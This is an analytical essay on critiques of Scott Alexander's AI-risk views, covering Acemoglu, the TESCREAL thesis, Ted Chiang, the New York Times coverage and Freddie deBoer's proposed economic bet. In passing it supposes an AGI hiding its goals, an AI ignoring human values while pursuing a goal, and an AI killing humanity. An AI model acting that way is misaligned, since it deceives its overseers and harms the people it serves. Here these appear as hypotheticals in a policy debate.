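Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* that a present danger is no evidence against a future one. He pointed out that nobody argues climate change can't cause famine in 2100 because it is already causing hurricanes. He added that work on present dangers and work on future ones help each other. For example, research into how a parole algorithm works might later help reveal whether an AGI is hiding its goals. He also thought superintelligence was a different sort of problem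 from a technology like electricity, which helps a police state too but has no aims of its own, because a superintelligent AI would be a new kind of actor.

Under a heading in which he called himself a hypocrite, Alexander admitted that he tends to "put down a lot of the narrow AI risk research" because he doesn't find it convincing. He stressed that this was his own opinion, not that of people who work on long-term risk. He gave the example of employment, where Acemoglu had cited one of his own papers as showing that firms which adopt 1% more AI hire about 1% fewer people. The same paper found "no discernible relationship" between exposure to AI and employment across whole occupations or industries. Alexander accepted that the surveillance of Uyghurs was real and terrible.

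Alexander is right about the logic, and he caught an overstatement. But just after calling the two causes natural allies, he admitted that he was unimpressed by work on present harms, which weakens his case for an alliance. The only claim he criticised in detail was about jobs, based on the evidence available in 2021. For algorithmic bias, he referred readers to an old book review.

Some of Alexander's readers offered a better argument for Acemoglu's side, that public attention is limited and long-term risk uses it up. Alexander replied the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?* on Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that nobody says we should worry about police faking evidence *instead of* police brutality, or about the war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war. He thought concern about one police abuse probably increases concern about the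 other, as sales of one product can help sales of another. He joked that Acemoglu could be right only if near-term and long-term AI risk were the only two rival goods in the intellectual universe.

Alexander also remembered an article arguing that money for research into curing disabilities should go to supporting disabled people instead. The argument makes sense there because one agency or charity may have a single budget for both. He didn't think AI was like that. Donors such as the Long-Term Future Fund and Elon Musk funded long-term AI safety, and if they lost interest in it, they would spend the money on pandemics or tunnels, not on algorithmic bias.

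This was a good answer about charitable money in 2021. It works less well for resources the two causes do share, such as the time legislatures have for AI, summit agendas, and the few graduates who want to work on AI policy.

The best evidence on public concern came later. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, a source of present harm, or a benefit. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more to begin with. Hoes was not partial to those who worry about existential risk. She announced the result with a reference to "sci-fi doom", which the LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually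 complements not substitutes* complains about.

However, people rating the seriousness of extinction risk and bias don't have to choose between them. They can call both very serious, and probably will a minute after reading a headline. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against the idea that frightening people about extinction makes them indifferent to bias, but much weaker evidence about editors or ministers, who have to leave some issues out.

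Warnings about extinction may not even attract much attention. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on them have failed to mobilise people for long. They report that in message tests with 1,063 respondents, concern about AI rose when the message was about jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who share Alexander's fears would help their own cause by talking more about present harms.

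Another version of the charge blames the companies for the distraction. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes how the promise that AGI is near skews debates about what AI is doing to society. Globaia recounts a case from Gebru and Torres in which investors walked away from Lesan AI, a startup that translates Ethiopian languages, because they believed OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, although the big models do badly in those languages. Money did move away from useful work here, but it moved because investors were confident in the big companies' products, and it would have moved even if nobody had feared those products. Alexander's forecasts may add to the impression that AGI is near, but his politics conflict with the companies' wish to build it quickly.

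### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2024 Gebru and Torres published *The TESCREAL Bundle* in the journal *First Monday*. The acronym in the title stands for seven movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human bodies and minds. Extropians, who formed the first organised transhumanist group, added a libertarian faith in boundless growth. Singularitarians expect AI to surpass humans and change everything very fast, and cosmists want our descendants to spread through the universe and remake it. The other three are rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, which are the movements closest to Alexander.

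The paper begins with history. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the project of improving the human stock by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley promoted the word "transhumanism" in 1957, two years before he became president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres regard modern transhumanism as a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose the improvements instead of a state imposing them. They then trace personal and financial ties. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later founded LessWrong, were both active extropians. The investor Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's institute and was an early backer of the AI company DeepMind. Most of Anthropic's first $704 million came from people close to these movements.

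The critics then argue that the old attitudes survived along with the personal ties. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risk listed "dysgenic pressures", the fear that less intelligent people will outbreed cleverer ones. The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for ranking people that, according to a former member of the movement, deducted points for an average IQ of 100.

In each of these movements, AGI leads either to paradise or to doom, and Gebru and Torres argue that people use both stories as reasons to build it. Paradise is the prize, and the threat of doom is taken as proof that only the right people can be trusted to do the building. Meanwhile, the work of building it does harm. Kenyan workers earned as little as $1.32 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters. A system meant to do everything also has no defined job, so engineers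 can't test whether it does its job safely. Gebru and Torres want researchers to return to "defined tasks for which we can develop safety protocols".

The argument about testing does not depend on the history. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion on scientific and social grounds, such as who gets to choose the field's goals and what makes a goal worthwhile.

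### What Torres says about Alexander

According to Globaia, the 2024 paper places Alexander among the rationalists. Torres was much harsher a year earlier in Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (January 2023), which quotes a leaked email from Alexander. In it, Alexander wrote that "human biodiversity" is "probably partially correct" and asked the recipient never to tell anyone. Torres explains the term as the view that groups differ in traits like intelligence for genetic reasons, and says there is no evidence for such genetic differences. The article cites Alexander and Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, as examples of scientific racism that longtermists tolerate. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Human biodiversity part 4* thinks Alexander's public position is not very different from the email, because he gave "moderate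 probability" to some such views in a later review.

Torres also quotes Alexander's blog as saying that "dysgenics is real", and likens this to Bostrom's claim. The two are only partly alike, because Bostrom listed the trend among threats to humanity's future, while Alexander concluded that it was too slow to be "apocalyptic".

Readers may well judge Alexander by these passages, which bear on whether to trust him about heredity. They have little to do with his case on AI, because no step in it uses a claim about human groups or genes. His forecasts also don't need a single scale of intelligence. He counts the jobs an AI could do and the fields in which it beats the best people, and METR measures the length of the tasks it can finish. Both could still be measured if "general intelligence" were a leftover from IQ testing that measured nothing real, even though it would then make no sense to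 say an AI had far more of it.

### The critics of the thesis

In the *Asterisk* essay *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym refers to something real. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cause deaths, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that the future will soon become very strange. Outsiders may need someone to point out those assumptions. Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen even put "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

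Brennan objects that Torres infers a shared creed from shared assumptions, when many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman. Brennan also objects that Torres treats lurid thought experiments as plans, although moral philosophers of every school discuss such cases and hardly anyone acts on them. Brennan thinks the disagreement over priorities is about facts. Someone who believes AI might kill everyone in thirty years will put it ahead of climate change, whatever they think about people in the distant future. This fits Alexander, whose 20% estimate concerns people who are mostly alive today.

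The thesis has some defence against the charge that it lumps people together. Globaia presents it as a claim about those who set the goals and provide the funding, not about everyone in AI. Torres had already written in 2023 that not every longtermist holds racist views, but that influential members express or tolerate them. Brennan never addresses the eugenics charge, and spends much of the essay on Torres's hopes for an end to economic growth, which Brennan says would kill premature babies who depend on technology. That may be a good objection to Torres's politics, but it has no bearing on Huxley or Bostrom.

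The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* objects to guilt by association. Torres had criticised the researcher Luke Muehlhauser for having worked at an organisation that Thiel funded, and by that reasoning a donation from Thiel would disgrace the Red Cross. The objection is fair as a defence of Muehlhauser's character, but a donor who pays for most of a field can still influence what it studies, so the funding history deserves attention even if everyone who took the money was blameless.

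Alexander seems never to have answered Gebru or Torres by name. His closest reply is the 2023 essay *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*, which credits the movement with saving about 200,000 lives. The essay defends what effective altruists have done but doesn't discuss the origins of their ideas.

### What a belief's origins can show

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, includes in its reading list an article on how eugenics shaped statistics. Galton developed correlation and regression while studying heredity, and researchers who look for racial bias in algorithms routinely use both. His purposes influenced which questions people asked with those tools, but they didn't make the arithmetic wrong.

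A belief's origins count against it when they suggest that people would have believed it whether or not it was true. A community that has hoped for superintelligence since the 1990s might well predict it too early, as Yudkowsky did. *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (Torres, 2025) lists his failed predictions, including a singularity in 2021. This is a reason to discount the community's hunches about dates, but a much weaker reason to discount the worries of people with other backgrounds. Acemoglu's own op-ed named Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the worried.

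A movement's origins are a better guide to whom it serves than to whether its claims are true. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the TESCREAL thesis to argue that the "humanity" AI safety promises to protect leaves out Black and other marginalised people. This criticism hardly applies to Alexander's 20% estimate for AI killing everyone, since nobody would be spared. It applies more to his further 30%, for futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its potential, because somebody has to decide which futures count as a loss. Somebody also has to choose the values that researchers try to give an AI. If nearly all of those people come from a few overlapping circles with the same donors, outsiders have good reason to ask for a say.

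*Whose Safety?* also observes that fear of apocalypse hasn't stopped these movements from building AGI, and has driven some of them to try to build it first. This part of the thesis applies most closely to Alexander. He wants a slowdown by treaty, but his fallback, which Buterin attacked, is a race led by the more careful companies. Gebru and Torres want the companies to give up on building AGI altogether.

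## Is the fear of AI a product of Silicon Valley?

Before Gebru and Torres published their history of these movements, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang explained the fear of AI more simply. He thought technology executives were mistakenly attributing their own behaviour to machines.

### Chiang's essay and Alexander's reply

In the BuzzFeed essay *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's example of an AI that is given the job of picking strawberries, redesigns itself to do it better, and ends up destroying civilisation to turn the whole surface of the Earth into strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, but technologists may find it plausible because their own companies behave that way. In his account, founders want exponential growth and a monopoly, and they go ahead without permission unless someone stops them.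 When they try to imagine superintelligence, he argued, they come up with "no-holds-barred capitalism".

Chiang also found it odd that an AI could be clever enough to defeat humanity but never step back and ask whether its plan was a good idea. He called this kind of reflection "insight" and said that corporations lack it too, because under capitalism the people in charge learn to replace their own judgement with the market's. He thought it ironic that people wanted to make future AI "friendly" when nobody had aligned Facebook's or Amazon's goals with the public good.

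Chiang concluded that the fears were probably sincere, because Mark Zuckerberg was complacent about AI even though a looming threat would have been a useful distraction for Facebook. But Chiang didn't think the fears reflected a real threat.

A month later, Alexander (2018) agreed with half of this in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He wrote that corporations and superintelligences would be alike because both pursue a goal relentlessly and neither is human. Everyone at Facebook knows that people value time with their friends offline, but the company has no incentive to act on it. An AI could understand human values and ignore them in the same way. This answers the point about insight well, and Chiang's own example supports it, because if a company full of thoughtful people can pursue a harmful goal, intelligence alone won't stop a machine from doing the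 same.

Alexander objected to the conclusion that AI must therefore be harmless. He wrote that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody infers from this that such plants will never exist. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2018) made the same objection, calling it a non sequitur to argue that because capitalism exists and superintelligence doesn't yet, only capitalism is dangerous.

Alexander, who is a psychiatrist, also objected that Chiang was in effect accusing Silicon Valley of projection, which means unconsciously seeing one's own traits in someone else. Alexander said he is very slow to assume this even of a patient. He described amateurs who hear a patient say "I think my husband hates our kids", decide that the patient is the one who hates them, and are shocked when the husband turns out to be abusing them. He added that anyone can find such resemblances anywhere, and offered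 the parody that physicists believe in black holes because star physicists suck up the money that should go to the humanities.

Finally, Alexander denied that the worry came from Silicon Valley. He traced it to Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. He said the philosopher David Chalmers and Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the tycoons did. He added that many Hollywood celebrities talk about global warming, but Hollywood's misconduct is not evidence about carbon dioxide.

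The chronology counts against Chiang's account, but where people lived is a weak defence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as former extropians, shared many of Silicon Valley's hopes, and Thiel helped to fund Yudkowsky's institute. The Hollywood comparison is also slightly too favourable to Alexander's side. Nobody in 2018 could measure a superintelligence the way physicists can measure the effects of carbon dioxide, so readers had to rely more on the judgement of the people who were worried, which makes those people's motives matter more.

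Some of Alexander's readers complained that he hadn't given any reason to fear AI. He answered that he would reply to an argument about AI itself if Chiang made one, and linked to his FAQ. A commenter pointed out that Chiang had made one in the essay, where he wrote that superintelligence is so vague an idea that it could as easily be a benevolent genie or a mathematician absorbed in obscure theorems. Other readers replied that a mathematician who cared only about theorems would want everyone's atoms for extra computing power, and that a harmless AI in one laboratory doesn't prevent a dangerous one in another. I put more weight on the second reply because it doesn't depend on a theory about what most minds would want.

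Others thought Alexander had missed the point of Chiang's essay, which they said was about capitalism. One of them added that profit-seeking companies are the most likely to build a dangerous AI, so restraining companies is part of the solution. This argument is close to the one in Alexander's 2014 essay on competition, and he and Chiang disagree less about companies than they appear to in their exchange.

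Chiang returned to the subject in the *New Yorker* in 2021. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports that Chiang argued an "intelligence explosion", in which programs design ever better programs without end, looks less plausible the more one examines its assumptions. METR's 2026 estimate for Anthropic suggests that such a process can start, but it does not suggest that the process can continue without end, which is the part Chiang doubted.

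### The *New York Times* article of 2021

In February 2021 the *New York Times* published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", an article by the technology reporter Cade Metz about Slate Star Codex and the rationalists. Alexander had deleted the blog the previous summer because the paper planned to print his full name, which he wanted to keep from his psychiatric patients.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had spent hours helping Metz, took the thesis of Metz's article to be that rationalism is a gateway to dangerous beliefs (*A grand anticlimax*, 2021). Metz gave a lot of space to the idea that rationalism leads people to the far right. He called Yudkowsky a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher". He also wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, two founders of DeepMind, shared the rationalists' belief that AI could turn against humanity, and that this belief made them feel they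 were among the few people prepared to build AI safely.

Aaronson found no false statements, only loaded wording and missing context. For example, Metz didn't mention that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, credits Yudkowsky with a central role in AI safety. Aaronson would have preferred to read about people calling for safety amid a mad rush to invest. But that version omits Metz's point that fear of AI gave the founders a reason to build it, which is the most interesting part of his sentence.

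One of the four charges Alexander answered was that he sided with Charles Murray on race. He denied it in *Statement on New York Times Article*, writing that the post Metz cited agreed with Murray only that poor people need a basic income, not lessons in coding. He is right about race, but the passage he quotes does touch on heredity, since it says that neither man would reduce *all* class differences to it. The leaked email that Torres later quoted also makes the denial look less complete.

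Accused of comparing "some feminists" to Voldemort, Alexander replied that he meant a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that he had since crossed out the line. He said the studies he had cited trace the small number of women in technology to a loss of interest by high school, and that he had found no average difference in ability between the sexes. As for his links to right-wing figures such as Thiel, he said he had a friend who knew Thiel and had once exchanged about two sentences with Thiel at a party. He added that he was a Democrat who had voted for Biden.

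None of these answers deals with AI, and Alexander's defenders mostly discussed politics too. In *Silicon Valley isn't full of fascists*, Noah Smith of Noahpinion pointed out that technology leaders had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms, so a decade of Slate Star Codex had evidently not moved them to the right. This fairly answers the political charge, but the blog could have greatly influenced how executives think about AI while having little effect on how they vote.

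### Money, ties and readers

Gebru and Torres traced donations and investments showing that technology fortunes paid for a good deal of the work on AI risk. But the order of events doesn't fit Chiang's story that the industry created the worry. Bostrom was writing about existential risk in 2002, years before DeepMind or OpenAI existed. If Metz's account of DeepMind is right, the worry helped to create part of the industry.

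Alexander's own ties to Silicon Valley are fairly loose. He said in 2021 that he had never been personally involved in the technology industry. His closest link since then is his work on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee.

Alexander says his blog became very popular among people in technology, especially for its writing on AI, though this doesn't show that he changed what their employers did. Kenneth Pike, who defends him in Quillette's *Scott Alexander, Philosopher King of the Weird People*, concedes that the readers may be mostly educated white men in that industry but thinks it's a mistake to stress the connection. He notes that many academics and doctors spoke up for Alexander in 2020. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* rates the rationalists' influence in Silicon Valley as far lower than the *Times* implied.

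It is harder to say whether the companies gain from fear of AI. Marcus thinks *AI 2027* works as marketing for them, and people who believe a product could take over the world may well want shares in the company that makes it. However, Alexander wants governments to slow the companies down, which would be bad for their business. In his June 2026 list of opinions on Astral Codex Ten, he counts their lobbying among the main obstacles to a pause and says he is "nervously but committedly" supporting activism for one.

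### Is it a religion?

Metz wrote about the rationalists again in August 2025 in "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", which covered their Berkeley campus, Lighthaven, and a ceremony called the Secular Solstice. In *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven* (2025), the LessWrong writer ZMD told Metz that he was pushing the religious angle too hard for a news article. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) instead criticized Metz for being too kind and for leaving out the Zizians, a breakaway group it considered probably a real cult.

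In *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, Greg Epstein, who trained as humanist clergy, finds digital gods, moral codes and threats of damnation in the technology world. Torres extends the TESCREAL thesis in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), arguing that people who fear AI and people who want to speed it up are in a "clash of eschatologies", a dispute within one faith about how the world ends.

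Alexander has made some predictions that these critics could cite. He puts a 66% chance on the singularity being "intimately related" to our universe being a simulation. He speculates that if AI kills us, the people running the simulation might be legally obliged to give us utopia anyway, which is very like an afterlife. He also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like utopia to the people living in it.

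But he lists "too weird" among the objections to the simulation argument, and he doesn't use the argument to get his dates for AGI or his 20% chance that AI will want to eliminate us. He also doesn't treat those numbers as doctrine, since he invited readers to fill in their own and promised to think hard about any number on which all the smart readers disagreed with him.

Alexander wrote that since he thinks an AI pause has a 40% chance of happening, perhaps he should cut his 20% estimate of AI risk to about 12%. He gave reasons for keeping it at 20%, such as that a pause might only delay the danger, but conceded that he may be too attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low. This concession is better evidence of social pressure on his beliefs than any resemblance to a church, and it suggests that the pressure is to sound moderate.

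### DeBoer and the "AI rapture"

The essayist Freddie deBoer thinks these beliefs come from an emotional need. His 2024 essay *The Temporal Copernican Principle* argues that we should be very slow to believe we live in a special time, because if humanity lasts 300,000 years and a person lives for 100, the chance that the great turning point falls within that person's life is tiny. He names Alexander among those he thinks forget this, and suggests they ask themselves whether they need their times to be important because they want to be important themselves.

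In *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism*, Alexander denied misunderstanding the principle and said deBoer was wrong. He also corrected deBoer's figure from 0.33% to 0.033%, which if anything helps deBoer's argument. A bigger problem is that the calculation treats every century as equally likely to contain the turning point. Alexander has since remarked that people discovered more technology between 2025 and 2026 than in the century after 4100 BC. If technology causes such turning points, they are much more likely when invention is fast. DeBoer accepts that special times can happen but asks for extraordinary evidence, so the dispute depends on how strong the evidence about AI is.

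A year later, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer wrote that we are all waiting for "the AI rapture". His example was an article by Alexander on screening embryos. He admired its care until near the end, where Alexander asked whether anyone would still be injecting insulin for diabetes in 2070, and "If not, what are we even doing here?" DeBoer was struck that so rigorous a writer could make such a casual remark without noticing the change in standards. The criticism is fair to the passage but less fair to Alexander's work as a whole, since he has argued at length elsewhere for the dates he predicts.

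DeBoer attributes the belief to dissatisfaction with modern life and the natural feeling that one's own time matters most. He compares it with many failed prophecies, including a Xhosa girl's, which persuaded her people to slaughter their cattle and caused a famine. He thinks the anger of AI's believers reveals these motives. But his own essay shows that anger is a poor guide to motives. He guessed that the political scientist Yascha Mounk was defensive about AI because chatbots were writing most of his work. Mounk objected strongly, and deBoer added a note accepting that the guess was wrong.

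DeBoer's explanation is also nearly the reverse of Chiang's. Chiang says executives fear a machine as ruthless as they are, while deBoer says believers want one that will rescue them from ordinary life. Both explanations could be true of different people, but neither writer offers a way to tell which people, or how much less they would believe without that motive.

### The wager

In February 2026 deBoer made a more testable claim, offering Alexander a $5,000 bet that the American economy would stay broadly normal until February 14, 2029. *AI and the Economy*, by the economist Arnold Kling, quotes deBoer as saying he chose economic measures because terms like AGI let people change the criteria. *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?*, a page on the play-money prediction market Manifold, lists his 17 conditions.

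| Area | DeBoer wins only if all of these hold |
| --- | --- |
| Jobs | Unemployment is at most 18%; at least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force; no occupational category has lost half its jobs |
| Growth | Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level; productivity has grown by no more than 8% in any year or 20% over the three years |
| Prices and shares | The S&P 500 is between 60% below and 225% above its starting level; inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year |
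| Companies | The median Fortune 500 profit margin is 2–35%; the five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value |
| White-collar work | Employment is down by no more than 35% in professional and business services, and no more than 45% in software, accounting, law, consulting and writing combined; real median pay in computing and mathematical jobs is down by no more than 60%; graduates still earn at least 30% more than people with only a high-school diploma |
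| Inequality | The Gini coefficient is below 0.60; the top 1% receive less than 35% of income; the top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth; median household income has not fallen by more than 40% relative to the mean |

Each limit is very generous, but deBoer loses if even one condition fails. If each had a 97% chance of holding and they were independent, he would win with probability 0.97¹⁷, or about 60%. At 95% each, it would be about 42%. The conditions are linked, since a slump that raised unemployment would also lower GDP and share prices, so his real chance is higher than multiplying the probabilities suggests, though no higher than the chance of the least likely condition. Manifold traders in February 2026 gave deBoer a 61% chance of winning, and Manifold's *Will the US economy still be normal* showed a 71% chance for one of the conditions alone.

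The riskiest condition may be the one about occupations. Traders disagreed about whether "category" meant a broad group or a narrow job such as interpreting and translating, which could shrink by half with little effect on the rest of the economy. DeBoer could also lose because of a war or a pandemic. And he could win even if AI had plainly transformed the world, since GDP could grow by 10% a year for three years without breaking his limit.

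Alexander did not accept the bet's date but offered to make the same bet for 2036. *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (Precariat Musings, 2026) quotes him as saying that his median for AGI was "more like early 2030s" and that such large economic effects might take a few years more. According to *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (TBPN Digest, 2026), a summary of an interview, deBoer took this response as the usual trick of making an extravagant claim and retreating to a safer one under pressure.

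The charge doesn't fit Alexander, who said in 2025 that his dates were later than those in *AI 2027*. It would fit someone like Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, who predicted that same month that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AI doesn't automate more than half of jobs until the late 2030s, so even 2036 is a little earlier than he expects.

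But deBoer had a good reason to refuse the later date on the original terms. He had set his limits for three years, and ordinary growth over ten years would bring the economy close to them. GDP growing at 3% a year would be 34% higher by 2036, just under his limit, and productivity would pass a 20% limit if it grew by only 1.9% a year. The two men would have had to widen the limits for a ten-year bet to be much of a test of AI's effects. They had not agreed on any terms when deBoer gave his interview on February 18.
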